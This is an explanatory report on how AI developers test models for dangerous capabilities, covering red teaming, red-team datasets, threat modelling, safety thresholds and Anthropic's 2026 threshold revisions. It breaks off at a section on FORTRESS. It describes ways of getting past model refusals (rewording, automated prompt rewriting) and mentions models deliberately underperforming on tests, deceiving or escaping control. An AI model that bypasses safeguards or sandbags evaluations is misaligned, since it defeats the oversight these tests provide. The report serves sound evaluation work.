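# Red-team datasets and scenario-based tests of dangerous AI capabilities, from training to after release

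## What these tests are and the stages of a model's life

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm if somebody misused the model or if the model acted on its own. Such harm could come from, for example, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, or AI systems that pursue tasks beyond human control. Some tests are lists of written questions. Others are simulated jobs in which the model has tools and a goal, or trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. The results inform decisions about whether to continue training a model, who may use it and what protections it needs.

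A developer might build a language model (an AI model that reads and produces text, including computer code) that is very good at finding faults in software. Customers want the model because it can help them find and fix faults in their own software, but a criminal could use it to find those faults first and break in. The developer has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, release it with restrictions or hold it back. Whether the model is safe is too broad a question to settle this, because it combines what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the protections around it hold. A test that answers one of these may give almost no information about the others.

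To measure what the model can do, testers might build an isolated copy of a small company's network, give the model the tools a human intruder would have, tell it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. They would want a low-refusal model, a version with its refusals reduced (some developers call it "helpful-only"), because refusals would hide the ability being tested. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls these tests "maximal capability evaluations". Testers look for the upper limit of an ability before protections are added, and may use extra training, careful prompting and added software to reach it.

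Propensity is what a model tends to do when given the chance. Testers study it without asking the model for an attack. For example, they might give the model an ordinary job, such as repairing a failing program, leave a password to an unrelated system in one of the files, and watch whether the model uses it. A model can have an ability without tending to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains. The paper also criticises using a model's questionnaire answers to measure how it will behave in real use. On that view, asking the model whether it would use the password is a poor substitute for observing what it does when it finds one.

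Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop people from misusing a capability. Testers take the role of a criminal and use the finished product with its safeguards in place. They reword requests, disguise them and keep trying, to get the same help with a break-in that the low-refusal model gave when asked. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output the tester wanted.

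Confusing the three leads to bad decisions. If the testers in the example had run the break-in task on the public version and the model had refused, they would have recorded a low score and learned nothing about its skill. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report on its members' practices, lists checks for refusals and deliberate underperformance among the steps of reliable measurement. The remedies also differ. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a news report from the autumn of 2026, a developer that finds strong hacking or biology skills might make the model decline certain tasks for the general public, while one that finds the model lying or doing things nobody asked it to do might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. In practice, developers test, fix and test again before they decide.

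### Red teaming

Much of this work is called red teaming, in which a group plays an adversary to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, for the side that modelled Soviet behaviour. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency used red teams from the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and the practice later spread through commercial computer security.

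Language models came next. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 before release. It eventually recruited 41, in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* (2023) describes this exercise and three other early ones that look quite different. Microsoft had more than 20 in-house specialists explore GPT-4 without added protections, and then more than 50 test the Bing chat product built on it, in weekly rounds. Google DeepMind used one language model to write roughly 500,000 questions for another, and an automatic scorer to identify harmful replies. Anthropic spent over 150 hours with biosecurity experts and taught them to get round the model's refusals so that they could see what information it could provide.

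Some of these exercises measured ability, others tested protections, and several did both. Feffer and colleagues mainly criticise this inconsistency. They examined six such exercises and found no agreement on purpose, on the version of the model to test or on what to report afterwards. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour uncovered had been published for only half of them. They warn that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for probing the model and neglecting the products, organisations and people around it. A company's bare statement that it "red-teamed" its model is therefore weak evidence. It becomes useful once the company adds who did the testing, on which version, for how long, and with what threat model (a description of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI could help them).

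### Fixed datasets and scenarios

A red-team dataset is a selected and checked collection of prompts, questions or conversations meant to expose harmful ability or behaviour. It differs from an ordinary benchmark in its intent. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use these collections, and they draw the line this way: benchmarks test factual accuracy or task performance, while people write red-team items to make a model fail. (Question sets that measure hazardous *knowledge* blur the line, since a high score there is the bad outcome.)

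In a scenario-based evaluation, the tester instead places the model, or people using it, in a simulated situation with a goal, tools and several steps. The isolated network in the example is a scenario. A dataset for the same threat might hold several hundred separate questions about kinds of software fault, each with an answer key. The questions test what the model knows about attacks, while the scenario tests whether it can combine that knowledge, recover when something fails and reach the goal, as many real attacks require.

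Scenarios are closer to real conditions than datasets, but developers don't use them alone, mostly because they take more resources and their results are harder to compare. With a dataset, developers can give the same items to every new model and to successive versions of one model, and quickly compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons built mostly on automated benchmarks take days, while closer tests of the specific skills that could remove an obstacle to an attack can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if they turn up something worrying. It says full simulations of a threat take so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible. Even those simulations use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, so they are not fully realistic.

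A dataset also preserves the blind spots of the people who made it. Feffer and colleagues recount that in one early exercise, some testers under time pressure kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Anthropic published the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to use. A model that resists all of them may still fail against attacks those testers did not think of in the time they had. Open-ended testing helps fill these gaps, and the two methods support each other. At Microsoft, examples that people found by hand while probing Bing chat became seeds for larger datasets, which the company used to measure how common each problem was.

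### The stages of a model's life

The tests described above assume a finished model, but a model is unfinished for most of its life, and the same test can mean different things a few months apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into stages from data collection to updates after release, and notes that they overlap in practice. For testing, it is convenient to start a little earlier than data collection and to treat use inside the company as a separate stage.

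While the developer is *planning a run*, the model does not exist yet, so the developer can only test related models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing models from earlier runs and small experimental models built in preparation for the new run, and using the results to try to forecast what the large model will be able to do. The developer also chooses the training data at this point, and can leave out some material that contains dangerous knowledge.

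The next stage is *pre-training*, in which the developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The product is a base model. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments, and can test any of them. But an early checkpoint may not yet follow instructions. Given an exam question, it may write three more exam questions, because it has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to reply. A benchmark score from this period may therefore be uninformative, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. A low score is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text, does work this early. If perplexity on specialist biology papers falls sharply, the model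 has probably learned something about biology, whether or not it can yet answer a question on the subject.

In *post-training*, the developer makes the base model usable by training it further, first on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The model learns to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse some of them. It may also become much more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to training models to work through explicit reasoning steps, and to letting them reason for longer when in use. A clean test result on the base model therefore doesn't guarantee a clean result after post-training. By this stage there may also be several versions of the model, including the low-refusal one. The Frontier Model Forum places tests of maximum ability in this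 stage, after the model has learned to follow instructions and before its protections are in place, because it generally performs best then.

The developer then builds a *system* around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. The added parts may include a chat window, web access, filters on inputs and outputs, and scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. These parts can expand what the model can do as well as limit it, so the developer in the opening example would want to test its coding assistant with the tools that customers will get.

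*Internal use* by the company's own staff, for instance to write code, often comes before any customer sees the model. This stage is nearly safe from some threats, such as misuse by amateur criminals, who have no access to the model. But the model can still take unexpected actions inside the company, and an intruder can steal its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model) and run it without the developer's filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that outsiders know very little about this stage.

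A developer can *release* a model through an app or through an interface on which other companies build their own products. In both cases, it can still change the safeguards or withdraw access. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it cannot take them back. Intermediate steps between internal use and full release include access for trusted partners and tight limits on volume. Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates.

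During a model's long *life after release*, users discover applications and ways of prompting that no tester tried. The developer also trains the model further, connects it to new tools and databases, and adjusts its filters, often without changing the model's name. Any of these changes can make an earlier test result obsolete. For example, if our developer tested its model in March without web access and added web access in June, the March test did not cover the product it now sells.

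### Where the practice came from and how it spread

Companies were already red-teaming language models when Shevlane and 20 co-authors published a general plan in May 2023 for testing specifically for *extreme* risks. The group came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and research institutes. They illustrated extreme risks with damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (roughly, a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running). They also proposed linking testing to decisions at each point from planning to deployment, including the decision to delay or pause a training run.

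Their scheme had two kinds of test, compared with three in the example above. "Dangerous capability evaluations" tested what a model could do, and "alignment evaluations" tested whether it would use those abilities to cause harm. Alignment evaluations also covered resistance to malicious users. The later practice of testing safeguards separately is useful because a developer can replace a filter in an afternoon but cannot retrain a model that quickly. The paper's rule of thumb still applies. It treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves.

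Google DeepMind published its first set of dangerous-capability tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024). The Frontier Model Forum cites the paper as an example of testing for maximum ability.

Governments had taken up the idea by then. A UK government document on emerging safety processes lists model evaluation and red teaming among the practices that many leading companies committed to in July 2023. A US executive order that October mentioned red teaming eight times. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

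Safety frameworks have been more lasting. In these documents, a developer states in advance which risks it will test for, when it will test, and what it will do about the results. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Some prescribe a set of protections once a model crosses a threshold, while others require a second assessment, with protections in place, of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to decide on the response before anyone knows the result, when there is less commercial pressure to explain a bad result away.

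The first such framework dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models. Nine had capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven included plans for testers to try to draw out a model's full ability. Such plans matter because a threshold gives little protection if the test used to check it underestimates the model's ability.

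California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but testing by outsiders remains voluntary. At the end of September 2026, the heads of six large AI and chip companies signed a White House document that included pledges to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR found no law that requires the companies to use such an auditor or evaluator, and put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen.

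## From a threat scenario to a list of things to test

Threat modelling connects test scores, such as 14 correct answers out of 20, to the harms that capability thresholds describe, such as a person with little training building a weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers work with specialists in the field to pick a broad area of risk, write scenarios in which somebody causes severe harm, and design tests to fit those scenarios. A developer that starts from the tests it already has must then guess how the scores relate to an attack.

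### Working through one scenario

Suppose the developer from the previous section worries that its coding model could help an unskilled intruder attack a small company's network. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

A threat scenario begins with an actor and a harm. For example, someone with no training in computer security might have a laptop, a few hundred dollars and a month of free time, and want to lock the files of a 40-person firm for ransom. These details determine whom the developer should compare the model's users with, and how hard its testers should try to get dangerous help from the model. The Forum distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who might have the resources to remove a model's safety restrictions, from amateurs who rely on easily available tools and common tricks. The developer also has to explain why the harm is severe enough to count. An attack on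 one firm is not a catastrophe, but the result might be catastrophic if thousands of people became able to carry out such attacks, so the quantity that matters in this threat model is the number of successful attacks.

The developer then lists the steps of the attack and asks security experts what stops this person at each step today. A step that stops most people who would attempt it is a bottleneck.

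| Step | What stops an amateur today | Skill to test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a company | Very little | None |
| Get into one machine | Some difficulty, but ready-made tools exist | Low priority |
| Spread to the rest of the network | **Bottleneck:** networks differ, and an amateur cannot tell why a tool has failed | Reaching the file server in an isolated replica, starting from one ordinary staff account |
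| Lock the files | Very little, once the person has control | None |
| Collect the money without being identified | **Bottleneck:** amateurs leave traces | Completing a simulated task without leaving records that identify the attacker |

The experts concentrate on the bottlenecks because help with the hard steps raises the chance of a successful attack far more than help with the easy ones. Suppose the amateur has a 90% chance of getting through each of the three easy steps and a 5% chance at each of the two hard ones. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9³ × 0.05², or about 0.2%. A model that makes all three easy steps certain raises this only to 0.25%. A model that lifts one of the hard steps to 80% raises it to about 3%, and a model that does so for both raises it to about 47%. Among 1,000 would-be intruders making one attempt each, help with both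 hard steps would raise the expected number of successful attacks from about two to about 467. A model could therefore do very well on a test of the easy steps without making a successful attack much more likely.

The developer must then turn each bottleneck into a task it can measure. According to the Forum, a good task is a reliable stand-in for the real skill, is technically practical to run, and has had its difficulty checked against known levels of ability. For spreading through the network, testers can put a low-refusal model in the replica and count how often it reaches the file server. Testing the model alone is cheaper than recruiting amateurs to work with it. If the model can do the step unaided, somebody who can only start it and wait can probably do it too. A failure is harder to interpret, because a person working with the model might notice that it was repeating the same steps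 and correct it.

Finally, the developer uses human results to set a threshold, the score that would cause concern. Suppose professional security testers reach the file server in 80% of attempts and amateurs with a search engine in 5%. The Forum reports that developers may use expert performance as the threshold for ruling out risk, reasoning that a bottleneck still holds if novices with the model do much worse than experts. It also recommends leaving a margin for better prompting and tools, which users often discover soon after a release. Our developer might therefore set its threshold at 50% rather than 80%.

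The number of attempts then matters a good deal. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so its true success rate could easily be above the 50% line. Thirty successes in a hundred give an interval of about 21% to 40%, which is much better evidence that the model falls short. Choosing 50% as the line remains a judgement that more attempts cannot settle, and the Forum calls deciding what performance meaningfully lowers a barrier one of the most challenging parts of these assessments.

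### Three kinds of assessment

A developer that did all of this for every model would spend most of its time on models plainly weaker than ones already on the market. The Forum describes three kinds of assessment that differ in the resources they need and in what they can establish.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. The developer can stop there if it judged last year's model safe without special protections and the new coding model consistently scores lower on security benchmarks. It can also stop if the two models score about the same and the new one will get the same safeguards. This is the quickest of the three, but because it only compares the two models, any mistake in the judgement of the old model carries over to the new one.

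The developer needs to examine a new model more closely when it is better than any suitable reference. How closely depends on the model's distance from the threshold and on how well benchmark scores predict real ability. A modest gain may be acceptable when the model is so far from the threshold that even a large measurement error would not put it near, but a few points could matter when it is close. Many developers also decide in advance that an improvement of a certain size, or the passing of a set period, will trigger fuller testing regardless. A new type of ability can trigger it too. If a model gains a skill that could help somebody with laboratory work, the Forum thinks it may deserve a thorough assessment even when its general scores are unremarkable.

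A *bottleneck assessment* tests the skills in the right-hand column of the table. It can take weeks, while a comparison takes days. If the model clearly cannot spread through the replica network, the developer can argue that amateurs would remain stuck at that step even if everyone had the model. One remaining bottleneck may be enough for this argument. If the model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or go on to a simulation.

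A *threat simulation assessment* runs a large part of the scenario from end to end. Our developer might recruit people with no security training, give half of them the model, and have everybody attack the replica (a later section covers such trials). The main advantage is that the developer can watch where participants get stuck instead of assuming it knows where the bottlenecks are. It can also combine the difference between the groups with estimates of how many people would actually attempt the attack, and repeat the exercise to see whether its planned safeguards are adequate. Because these studies are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from available models in general, instead of tying each one to a release.

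Developers do not always follow this order. They may run two kinds of assessment at the same time, or use an occasional simulation to check whether the score they chose for a bottleneck test corresponds to real success. A developer confident in its safeguards may apply them early and finish the detailed testing during a limited release.

### The thresholds developers have set

The thresholds are short, and their wording shows the choice of actor, harm and bottleneck. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The weapons need not be new. For models in this class, Anthropic promises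 to maintain filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on users exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the weights.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that currently holds such a team back. This means the team could use the model to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Fixing the year prevents each new model from looking harmless because it is only slightly better than the one before.

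Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). According to the policy, doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce progress twice as fast.

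The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The unskilled intruder belongs under High, which in cybersecurity covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown faults in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

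The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. The level for weapons of mass destruction concerns models that help actors with low to medium resources in ways that lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". This description doesn't specify a task, so testers still have to do most of the work of turning the published level into a test.

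Developers also disagree on which threats need a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not include cyberattacks among its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd.

### How Anthropic's thresholds moved in 2026

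Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy bound the company more tightly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the original policy required protections for each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

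Anthropic then revised two thresholds in the months before its *Risk Report* of August 2026, which describes the changes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and the revision replaced that phrase with "functionally substitute". In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic had judged that its best model could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. By August, it thought its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant actors. They did not meet the new threshold, but it would have been hard to explain why they did not meet the old one.

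There is a respectable reason for the new wording. "Significantly help" leaves open what kind of help matters, whereas the revised policy identifies scarce expertise as the primary barrier and makes the test whether the model removes it. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also complains more generally that thresholds were set in advance to bind the company when a model reached them, but he now expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules can sometimes be relaxed, but thinks the bar should be much higher when the change responds to a pending event.

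The revised threshold for AI research has more specific conditions. Anthropic probably changed it because its clearest tests of research ability had saturated, meaning they no longer registered improvements. A company can still measure the pace of its own progress when its models get full marks on every test. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

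METR, which had access to internal data, soon questioned that judgement. It estimated that capability scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the estimate doesn't show whether the company has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

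On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. One day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two conclusions are consistent because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. No single model's test scores would have led to the 10 November decision.

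### What a pass or a fail shows

A model "passes" a test of dangerous capabilities when it succeeds at the worrying task, but this does not necessarily mean that the model is dangerous. It may answer difficult virology questions whose answers are in any good textbook, which adds little to what an attacker could already do. An attacker may also still need restricted materials or specialised facilities. Simulations also remove some obstacles. Participants receive a clear goal and working equipment, and our replica network may have no security staff to notice the intrusion and disconnect the machine.

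Safeguards can also keep risk low when ability is high. In its February report, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had high biological and chemical knowledge, but rated the risk from non-novel weapons as very low but not negligible, largely because of the protections around the model. If a model passes a capability test, the result is best read as a reason to test further or to add protection.

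A model's failure can mislead in the other direction, which is more dangerous because developers rely on such failures when they release a model without special safeguards. The model may have failed because of a bad prompt or a poor connection to its tools, which a motivated user could quickly fix. It may also have refused the task or deliberately underperformed. The Forum adds that testers usually examine one model at a time, while an attacker can use several, such as one that plans well and another that carries out the plan. Because tools keep improving after a test, the Forum suggests that developers may treat a result as valid only for a limited period.

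### Wrong bottlenecks and unpublished reasoning

Even a well-run test can miss a threat if it measures the wrong step. In the Forum's biology example, experts may agree that thinking up a new threat is a bottleneck, but a model that fails a test of that step may still help an attacker in ways nobody evaluated. In the network example, the experts assumed that the intruder has to spread from machine to machine. But he might instead trick the firm's administrator into giving him access to everything at once. A model that writes persuasive messages could help him do that even if it fails the replica test every time.

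A bottleneck can also be weaker than it looks. With one of the two hard steps removed, the amateur's chance of success was about 3% per attempt. If each attempt takes little time or money and he tries 30 firms, his chance of at least one success is about 59%. The remaining bottleneck protects any one company fairly well but gives companies as a group little protection. Whether the developer's test plan is sound therefore depends on its assumptions about retries, the time and money each attempt takes, and alternative routes. Outsiders can check those assumptions only if the developer publishes them.

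Developers have mostly published little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for risk identification, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would have scored only 47% on risk identification.

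Two of their findings bear on the choice of bottlenecks. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so they may never test for a threat missing from the original list. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one.

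The scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues graded published documents, and a company may do careful modelling that it never publishes. They also graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, using criteria from an earlier proposal by a group that included one of the co-authors. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they scored. Still, the documents usually left out the reasoning a reader needs to understand why a given test should be reassuring.

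Developers reply that publishing everything would help the wrong people. A full threat model for a biological weapon would list the steps, mark the ones where most attackers fail and explain how to get past those steps. Anthropic says it redacts text from its reports when it expects the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument about METR's findings on AI research in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

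The reply is convincing for the steps of an attack but much less convincing for the rest. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how much risk a company will tolerate, who can stop a release, or why a threshold is set at 50% rather than 30%. A developer can show the sensitive material in full to outside reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. METR worked on these terms, and kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk stayed redacted, so the public has to trust METR about them.

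## How red-team datasets are written and checked

The test items in a red-team dataset are either exam questions, which measure a model's ability, or adversarial prompts, which test its safeguards.

An exam question needs an answer that experts agree on and that a model cannot easily guess. An adversarial prompt has no correct answer, so it needs some other way to judge whether the reply would help anyone do harm. It also needs a harmful aim and wording that gets past the safeguards of at least some models.

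### From an idea to a finished item

Authors first choose a category of harm, and how they choose it affects what the dataset covers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts from threat models. It sets out the stages of a biological, cyber or chemical attack, and its questions cover what an attacker would need to know along the way. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of adversarial prompts from the company Scale AI, starts from US and international law, such as the ban on chemical weapons and the statutes against organised crime. The law provides a defensible list of harms but doesn't identify what holds offenders back, so a prompt can concern a serious offence and still request information that most offenders already have.

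Items can come from specialists such as virologists, who know which problems are hard in practice, or from experienced red-teamers, who know which wordings tend to work on a model. A language model can also draft thousands of them. Some dataset builders collect real attempts instead. One of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed built a dataset from an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot.

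Someone other than the author should review each draft item. At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question. For FORTRESS, an independent expert read each prompt to confirm that it tested safeguards against a real risk to national security or public safety. When the subject is hazardous, reviewers also have to decide whether the item itself is too dangerous to publish.

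Removing duplicates matters because repeated requests can distort the attack success rate. Suppose 200 of 500 prompts are rewordings of one request, and attacks succeed on those 200 and on 100 others. A developer that teaches its model to refuse that one request cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 20%, although the model handles everything else as badly as before. A program can find near-identical sentences, but it is worse at spotting the same request in different words. One interviewee complained that BeaverTails, a widely used set of 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, contains more than 100 harmful actions, most of which restate the same one.

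The author also has to write down what counts as a pass. For a multiple-choice question, this is the correct letter. For an open reply, it can be a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the content, such as whether the reply gives specific quantities. Simpler checks can misjudge replies. A search for alarming words can flag fictional bomb instructions that would not work, and a search for an apology can count a reply as a refusal even if it goes on to answer in full. In tests by the group Tech Against Terrorism, which The National reported, one set of results had 57% refusals and another 15% "hedged compliance", where the model opens with a warning and then supplies everything the user asked for. A checker that read only the first sentence could have recorded 72% refusals.

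Dataset authors also need something to compare a model's score with. For knowledge questions, they can give the same questions to human specialists. For adversarial prompts, an ordinary web search is a natural comparison, and Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how far each model went beyond what a search would find. Authors may also split the items into a public part, which other researchers can use and criticise, and a held-out part, which models cannot have trained on.

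### Knowledge questions

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, or at least $48 a question. Publishing the most dangerous questions with their answers would help attackers, so the set instead covers prerequisites for the dangerous knowledge, single components of it, and related topics that stop short of it. A model that cannot answer these questions probably cannot answer more dangerous ones either.

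Li and colleagues checked whether the milder public questions could stand in for hazardous ones, using 122 biology questions that their experts had flagged as too sensitive to publish. They applied unlearning, which alters a model's internal workings to remove its knowledge of a topic. In Yi-34B, the larger of the two models they used, accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Its score on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, though the method also removed some knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Both before and after unlearning, the models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. The public questions were therefore a reasonable substitute, at least in biology and for two small models of the time.

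Those scores are now out of date. A low score still suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, but a high score does not show that the model could combine the facts into an attack. *SciHazard* (2026), a newer benchmark covering 12 disciplines, criticizes WMDP and similar sets more harshly, arguing that they test factual recall rather than anything a person could act on.

The Virology Capabilities Test has an advantage for setting thresholds because it compares models with human experts. Knight and colleagues report that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored at the 53rd percentile of expert virologists, and that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored at the 94th. Raw accuracy alone would not show that OpenAI's models had moved from the middle of the expert group to near the top in about five months.

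Both results are old for this field. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more to real-world risk.

Neither test shows what a finished product would do for a malicious user. Knight and colleagues point out that WMDP and the virology test consist of direct questions, with no attempt to get around a refusal. They add that developers may not intend their safeguards to block such questions.

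### Earlier sets of adversarial prompts

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks in an early attempt to measure safeguards at scale. They relied on people's judgements to define which outputs were harmful. This let testers report harms that nobody had listed, but left no fixed standard for checking the dataset's coverage.

HarmBench, published in 2024, instead used a standard list of harms such as violence, hate and self-harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues count about 2,400 test cases in it. According to Knight and colleagues, it drew on the earlier AdvBench set and a 2023 competition, and added copyright and image-based cases. A standard set gives researchers a comparable number for each model's resistance to attack, which many of them want, but an average over such different categories is a poor measure of dangerous capabilities. For example, a model could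 improve its score by no longer reciting copyrighted song lyrics. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts before using the set because their labels did not match his understanding of copyright.

StrongREJECT, another set from the same period, came with an AI grader that follows a rubric and does not merely look for refusal phrases. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, ran its prompts on eight models from 2024. The attack success rate was 7.67% on the weakest, 1.28% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The percentages fit a set of 313 prompts.)

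GPT-4o's attack success rate was about 75% on prompts from ReNeLLM, a program that rewrites harmful requests, so those low rates did not show that the models were hard to attack. The rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model, so a company that reports 1% without naming the prompts tells readers very little.

### Why FORTRESS pairs each prompt with a harmless one

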